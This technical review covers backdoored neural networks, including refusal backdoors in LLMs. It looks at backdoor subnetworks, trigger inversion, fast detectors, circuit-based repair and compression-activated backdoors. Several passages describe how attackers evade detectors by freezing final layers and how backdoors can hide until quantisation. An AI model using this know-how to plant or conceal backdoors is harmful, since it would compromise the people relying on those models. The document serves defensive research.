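The vision transformer's FLOP count seems to leave out attention between image patches. Judging by its name, the model probably divides a 32×32 image into 256 patches of 2×2 pixels. Two FLOPs per parameter per patch comes to 8,475 million, which is almost the whole published figure. Attention in a standard transformer of this size should add several hundred million more. Attention compute also shrinks only in proportion to the number of heads kept. If attention added 700 million FLOPs to the full model and 140 million to the subnetwork, the subnetwork would use 5.1% of the full model's FLOPs instead of 3.9%.

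Other papers give less information. Chen and colleagues describe their winning Trojan tickets by the share of weights removed.

Yu and colleagues report the size of their circuits as a share of neurons, which makes the possible saving look larger than it is. Their masks cover the attention and feed-forward layers but not the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back. In Llama-3.1-8B, each table has 525 million weights, and together they make up 13% of the model's parameters. Even a perfectly extracted 1.7% refusal circuit would therefore need more than 13% of the parameters, unless the researcher also trimmed the vocabulary. The output table alone accounts for 7% of the weight operations for each generated token.

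### Why fewer operations may not save much time or energy

A processor has to fetch weights and inputs from memory before it can multiply them, and on a small device this can take longer than the arithmetic. ResNet-18 shows how much the balance can vary. These three layers perform exactly the same number of MACs:

| Layer | Weights | MACs | Data moved at one byte per number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1, 64 channels | 36,864 | 37.7 million | 168 KB |
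| Stage 3, 256 channels | 589,824 | 37.7 million | 623 KB |
| Stage 4, 512 channels | 2,359,296 | 37.7 million | 2,376 KB |

The last column counts each weight, input and output once. Suppose a device can perform 50 billion MACs per second and read or write 1 GB of memory per second, doing both at the same time. The arithmetic takes 0.75 milliseconds in each layer, but moving the data in stage 4 takes 2.4 milliseconds, so that layer takes about three times as long as the others.

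When a language model generates text for one user, its speed depends even more on memory, because the processor has to read each weight again for every token. The number of bytes read then mainly determines the speed. A subnetwork small enough to stay in the processor's fast on-chip memory could be much faster than you would expect from its MAC count.

Narrow networks also have overhead that doesn't shrink. A subnetwork cut out in this way has as many layers as the original, and starting each layer takes some time. If a network takes 20 milliseconds to do its arithmetic and 1 millisecond to start its layers, cutting the arithmetic to 4% leaves 1.8 milliseconds, or 9% of the original total. Many processors also handle channels in fixed groups. Hardware that works in blocks of 16 would pad 51 channels to 64 and do 57% more arithmetic than necessary, so 48 channels may be a better choice if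 the backdoor still works at that width.

In Luo and Chow's tests, extracting the subnetwork reduced server time by only 20% on its own, although that time also included unlearning on the full model.

A 96% cut in MACs may not cut energy use by 96%. Reading a number from off-chip memory usually takes far more energy than multiplying it, and a device also uses power while idle.

### What to report

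The only reliable way to find the latency is to time both networks on the target device, with the same software, numerical precision and batch size. A batch size of one is right if the device will handle inputs as they arrive. It helps to discard the first few runs, which include one-off setup time, and to report the median and the slowest 5% of the rest.

This table lists the figures a paper should give, with values for Luo and Chow's ResNet-18. The channel counts, MACs and bytes come from the layer widths, and the rest are published figures.

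| Measure | Full network | Subnetwork | What to specify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept units | 4,800 channels | 950 channels (19.8%) | The type of unit and the number kept in each layer |
| Parameters | 11.17 million | 0.444 million (4.0%) | Whether the count includes embeddings |
| MACs | 555.4 million | 21.4 million (3.8%) | Input size, and whether the count includes attention |
| Bytes | 44.7 MB | 1.8 MB (4.0%) | Numerical precision, and any storage for positions |
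| Measured latency | Not reported | Not reported | Device, software and batch size |
| Attack success rate | Over 99% | 99.98% | Share of clean inputs that get the same output |
| Clean accuracy | Not reported for the individual models | 14.60% | Accuracy expected from guessing (10% here) |

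## Using the subnetwork on constrained hardware

On a small device, a backdoor subnetwork saves resources when it does a job that would otherwise need a second full-size network, such as searching for the trigger or checking inputs. It cannot replace the full model, because it can no longer do the model's normal job.

### Searching for the trigger

Trigger inversion benefits most from a small network, because the optimiser has to run the network many times. In Sanitizer, the server looks for a set of pixels p and a pattern Δ that minimise

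L(f_s((1 − p)·x + p·Δ), t) + λ|p|,

where f_s is the subnetwork, x is a clean image and t is the suspected target class. The first term is low when the pattern makes the subnetwork output class t, and the second keeps the pattern small.

Luo and Chow compared Sanitizer with a baseline that runs a complete search on every client's full model in every round of joint training. The comparison used 20 clients, 200 rounds and one server GPU with 32 GB of memory. Sanitizer searches only a subnetwork containing 20% of the units in each layer. It also spreads the search over the rounds, making two passes over the data in each round and starting from the pattern found in the previous round.

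| Network | GPU memory per client model | Server time per round |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1,322 MB → 194 MB (85% less) | 142.5 s → 28.1 s (5.1 times faster) |
| MobileNetV3 | 273 MB → 65 MB (76% less) | 84.9 s → 17.5 s (4.9 times faster) |

The abstract reports an 85% cut in memory and a speedup of at least five times. MobileNetV3, the network designed for small devices, achieves neither. Its final clean accuracy was also 2.7 percentage points lower than with the baseline, compared with 1.5 points for ResNet-18.

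Luo and Chow also tested each change separately on ResNet-18:

| Version | GPU memory | Server time per round |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1,322 MB | 142.5 s |
| Subnetwork only | 196 MB | 113.4 s |
| Spreading only | 1,318 MB | 69.6 s |
| Both | 194 MB | 28.1 s |

Nearly all the memory saving comes from the subnetwork. Memory falls to 15% of the baseline, although the subnetwork has only 4% of the parameters. This is probably because the search must store every layer's output for the backward pass, and those outputs shrink only in proportion to the number of channels.

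It is harder to separate how much time the subnetwork saves from how much spreading saves. The subnetwork cuts the time by 20% without spreading and by 60% with it. Spreading saves 73 seconds on the full network and 85 seconds on the subnetwork, although it should save less on the subnetwork, where each pass should take less time. The runs may have differed in some other way, so the combined speedup is more reliable than the separate estimates.

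Lower memory use also lets the server process more models at once. Its GPU could hold about 25 full client models or more than 175 subnetworks. In a ten-round test, the baseline took over 4,500 seconds with 75 clients, while Sanitizer took less than 1,000 seconds with up to 150.

Someone inspecting a single finished model will save less time because the search can't be spread over training rounds. The best guide to the savings is the subnetwork-only result of 85% less memory and 20% less time. In joint training, when Luo and Chow sanitised only the final model, the malicious triggers still succeeded 98.06% of the time, possibly because that model mixed the backdoors of all the clients.

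### Checking inputs while the model runs

A subnetwork can also run beside the full model and flag inputs that contain the trigger. The full model still has to process every input, so the subnetwork adds to the total cost. These are the multiply-accumulate operations (MACs) per image for ResNet-18:

| What runs on each image | MACs | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full model alone | 555 million | 1.00 |
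| Full model and a 4% subnetwork | 577 million | 1.04 |
| Full model and a second full-size network | 1,111 million | 2.00 |
| The three full-size networks of BaDExpert | 1,666 million | 3.00 |

If the defender knows the target class, the second network only needs to run when the full model outputs that class. With ten equally common classes and few attacks, this happens for about a tenth of the images. Average compute per image is then 1.004 times that of the full model alone if the second network is the subnetwork, and 1.10 times if it is full-size. The subnetwork therefore saves much less compute than it would if the second network ran on every image.

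A low-compute detector is useful only if it rarely rejects clean inputs, and Luo and Chow did not test their subnetworks as detectors. If a detector rejected every image on which the subnetwork and the full model agreed, it would reject roughly one clean image in seven, because the subnetwork classifies 14.60% of clean images correctly and the full model classifies most of those correctly too.

Flagging only the target class would reduce these false alarms. But if the subnetwork gives most clean images the target label, the detector would reject nearly every genuine image of that class. A traffic-sign system, for example, might reject nearly every real speed-limit sign. The defender therefore needs to measure false alarms separately for the target class. Comparing the two networks' probabilities, as BaDExpert does, may work better than comparing their labels.

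The refusal circuit in SafeSeek looks more promising as a detector because it responds to every triggered prompt and almost no clean ones. But Yu and colleagues ran it as a mask on the full model, so using it this way would double the compute needed to process each prompt. A version extracted from the model could share the token tables already in memory, but it would still have to run the output table for each generated token.

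Reverse Backdoor Distillation, which Yao and colleagues proposed in 2024, makes a small detector by distillation, which trains one network to copy another's behaviour. The detector therefore does not have to be part of the original network and can be designed to suit the device.

### Repairing the model

Deleting a backdoor barely shrinks the model. Removing 0.42% of the neurons from Llama-3.1-8B stopped the refusal backdoor, but would save at most about 70 MB of the model's 16 GB at two bytes per weight. The benefit is that the device can run the repaired model without a detector.

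A second option is to retrain only the units in the backdoor circuit. Yu and colleagues call this Safety Circuit Tuning. They freeze all the other weights and train the circuit on clean data for 16 passes. They compared it with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the method they had used to plant the backdoors:

| Refusal backdoor | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of parameters trained in circuit tuning | 2.0% | 5.8% |
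| Attack success rate (ASR) before and after circuit tuning | 100% → 0% | 98.8% → 0% |
| GSM8k score (mathematics) with the backdoor | 72.5% | 80.3% |
| GSM8k score after circuit tuning | 68.4% | 81.8% |
| GSM8k score after LoRA | 68.8% | 82.3% |
| GSM8k score after deleting the removal set | 72.0% | 86.3% |

The main text says that circuit tuning trains about 1% of the parameters, but the appendix gives the higher figures in the table. The appendix also counts LoRA as tuning the whole model, which makes circuit tuning look more parameter-efficient than it is. If the LoRA comparison used rank 16, as the planting step did, it trained at most about 42 million parameters on Llama, equal to 0.5% of the model's size, compared with about 160 million for circuit tuning.

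Circuit tuning uses less memory than training every weight. The gradients and running averages that Adam needs would take 96 GB for all of Llama and 1.9 GB for the circuit. To get this saving, the software has to store the circuit's weights separately, because standard tools calculate gradients for whole matrices. Each training step still runs the full model forwards and sends gradients back through its layers. Yu and colleagues say circuit tuning uses far fewer resources but give no training times or memory figures.

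Deletion is the better repair to try first because it needs no further training and preserved the mathematics score better on both models. Circuit tuning is worth trying if some of the backdoor remains. On Qwen, deletion left an ASR of 5.5% on prompts from a new dataset, and circuit tuning reduced it to zero.

### When extraction pays for itself

A small device can rarely extract the subnetwork itself, because the search requires the full model and its gradients. SafeSeek's mask search takes about 30 minutes on data-centre hardware. A server can run the search once and send the result to every device that runs the model, which for 1,000 devices works out to about 1.8 seconds of server time per device.

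For a detector, the break-even point is the compute used for extraction divided by the compute saved per input. Suppose a server extracts a ResNet-18 subnetwork by running clean unlearning on 500 images for 15 passes. A training step takes about as much compute as three forward passes, so extraction takes the equivalent of 500 × 15 × 3 = 22,500 forward passes. The subnetwork saves 0.96 of a forward pass per image compared with a full-size second network, so it breaks even after about 23,400 images, or six and a half hours at one image per second. The real figure could be lower, because a full-size detector also needs some training, or higher once the checks on the subnetwork are included.

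If the server can repair the model, sending out the repaired version is usually better than sending a detector, because it adds no work on the device and cannot raise false alarms. A detector makes more sense when the repair doesn't stop the attack or lowers normal accuracy too much. It may also suit an owner who wants a record of attempted attacks. Either way, each new version of the model needs a new extraction, so frequent updates add to the work.

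### Shrinking the whole model

Some defences remove the backdoor and compress the model at the same time. Clean and Compact, from 2024, does this for trained models, and Lockdown, from 2023, does it during joint training. The smaller model they produce can replace the original on the device because, unlike a backdoor subnetwork, it can still do the normal task.

Xiao, Huang and colleagues, in *CL-Guard*, describe a defence of this kind for edge devices, such as cameras and sensors that run models locally. It works as follows:

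1. Score how much each neuron contributes to the model's answers on clean images.
2. Search for a set containing 60% of the neurons that preserves accuracy well when the others are off.
3. Train the network on clean images with the other neurons off, so that the normal task depends less on them.
4. Train a sparse version and a full version together, with each learning from the other's outputs, then keep the sparse one.

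The defender can keep between 50% and 100% of the weights in the final version. Keeping fewer usually reduces both accuracy and protection, although it improved protection against an attack that blends its trigger into the whole image.

With 10% of the training data, CL-Guard cut the average attack success rate (ASR) of 11 attacks on CIFAR-10 to 2.6% and left average clean accuracy at 92.5%. On Tiny ImageNet, it cut the average ASR of nine attacks to 2.1%, but accuracy fell from 57.2% to 52.5%.

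The savings on a device are less clear. The paper reports no running times, memory use or operation counts. CL-Guard also removes scattered weights, so a network with half its weights left would run no faster on ordinary dense kernels. Stored at eight bits per remaining weight, plus one bit per original position to mark whether the weight was kept, it would take up 62.5% of the original space.

### Scanning a model without extracting anything

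A device owner may only want to know whether a model has a backdoor. Two detectors from 2026 check for one in milliseconds by examining the end of the network, where it turns features into class scores. Yinbo Yu is the first author of both detector papers and did not work on SafeSeek.

*Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang et al., 2026) presents DFBScanner, which examines only the weights and biases of the final layer. Planting a backdoor often makes some of these values unusual, because the target class has to outscore all the others whenever the trigger is present. DFBScanner calculates up to 62 statistics for each class, such as the average weight and the bias, and combines them into a score. It flags the model if the pattern of scores differs too much from that of clean models.

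*Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) presents HTell, which feeds random numbers into a model's final layers as if they were image features. In a clean model with ten classes, the average probability for each class should be around 10%. If one class averages 60%, its share of the feature space is suspiciously large, and HTell flags it as the probable backdoor target.

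| Measure | DFBScanner | HTell |
|---|---|---|
| Time per model on a desktop computer | 1.05 ms (processor) | 12.7 ms (GPU) |
| Time per model on a Raspberry Pi 5 | 4.8 ms | 83 ms |
| Backdoored models detected | 97.2% of 4,320 | 99.0% of 4,850 |
| Clean models wrongly flagged | 4.2% of 382 | 2.1% of 426 |
| Models trained to set the thresholds | 1,024 | 570 |
| Detected after the attacker froze the final layers (CIFAR-10 / traffic signs) | 11.7% / 2.5% | 10.7% / 5.0% |

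DFBScanner's times exclude loading the model, which could easily take longer than the scan. The abstract gives a lower false-alarm rate of 0.95%, from a smaller test with 210 clean models.

Both methods need a large set of trained models for calibration, although one server can prepare the thresholds for many devices. A repository with many similar models can skip this step by comparing the models with each other. In a test of this approach with up to three backdoored models for each design and dataset, DFBScanner found 51 of the 54 backdoored models and flagged none of the 382 clean ones.

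An informed attacker can evade either detector by training a clean model, freezing its final layers and planting the backdoor in the rest. In the DFBScanner tests on CIFAR-10, this lowered the ASR by 9.4 percentage points and clean accuracy by 2.7 points. In the HTell tests, it lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points and did not reduce the ASR. Probing one block earlier raised HTell's detection rate against this attack to about 90%, but an attacker could presumably freeze that block too.

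Neither detector recovers the trigger or identifies which units to delete, so they work best as a first check. Suppose ten of the 1,000 image classifiers in a repository have backdoors. At the published rates, HTell would flag about 31 models, including 21 clean ones. If a full extraction takes ten minutes, examining the flagged models would take about five hours, compared with a week for the whole repository. Extraction would also help identify the false alarms.

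### Backdoors that appear after compression

Models for small devices often go through quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits by rounding it, or through pruning. Both change the network slightly, and an attacker can plant a backdoor that works only after this change. Yang, Xu and colleagues, in *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense*, call these conditional backdoors. If x* is an image x with the trigger added, y is its correct label and t is the attacker's target, then

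original model: f(x) = y and f(x*) = y

compressed model: f_c(x) = y and f_c(x*) = t.

The original model can therefore pass every test with the trigger, and a subnetwork extracted from it may not contain a working backdoor. The compressed model also behaves normally on clean images, so checking its accuracy on them will not reveal the problem.

The safest approach is to compress the model first, then search for a backdoor in the exact version that the device will run. Many quantised models do not support the gradients that a mask search needs, so a researcher can convert the weights to floating-point numbers, keeping their rounded values, and search that copy. Each compressed version needs its own test because a backdoor might be active at some compression settings but not others.

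Yang and colleagues also propose a defence to use before compression. It starts with clean unlearning to find the probable target class, then trains the model to give that class a much lower score on clean images of other classes. The penalty for each image is

max(0, z_t − z_best + 3),

where z_t is the target class's score and z_best is the highest score among the other classes. If these scores are 4 and 5, the penalty is 2. If they are 1 and 5, it is zero. The wider gap means that a trigger, or a small shift caused by rounding, is less likely to push the target class into first place. The method then deletes the final-layer inputs whose weights for the target class changed most, and briefly retrains the model on clean images.

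On CIFAR-10, this cut the ASR of seven ordinary attacks from at least 93% to below 1%. Yang and colleagues also tested two backdoors that quantisation activates and one that pruning activates. They applied the defence to the original model and measured the result after 8-bit quantisation or pruning half the network. They report that it worked against these attacks too. A device that uses 4-bit weights or heavier pruning would need a separate test, since those changes could shift the scores further.
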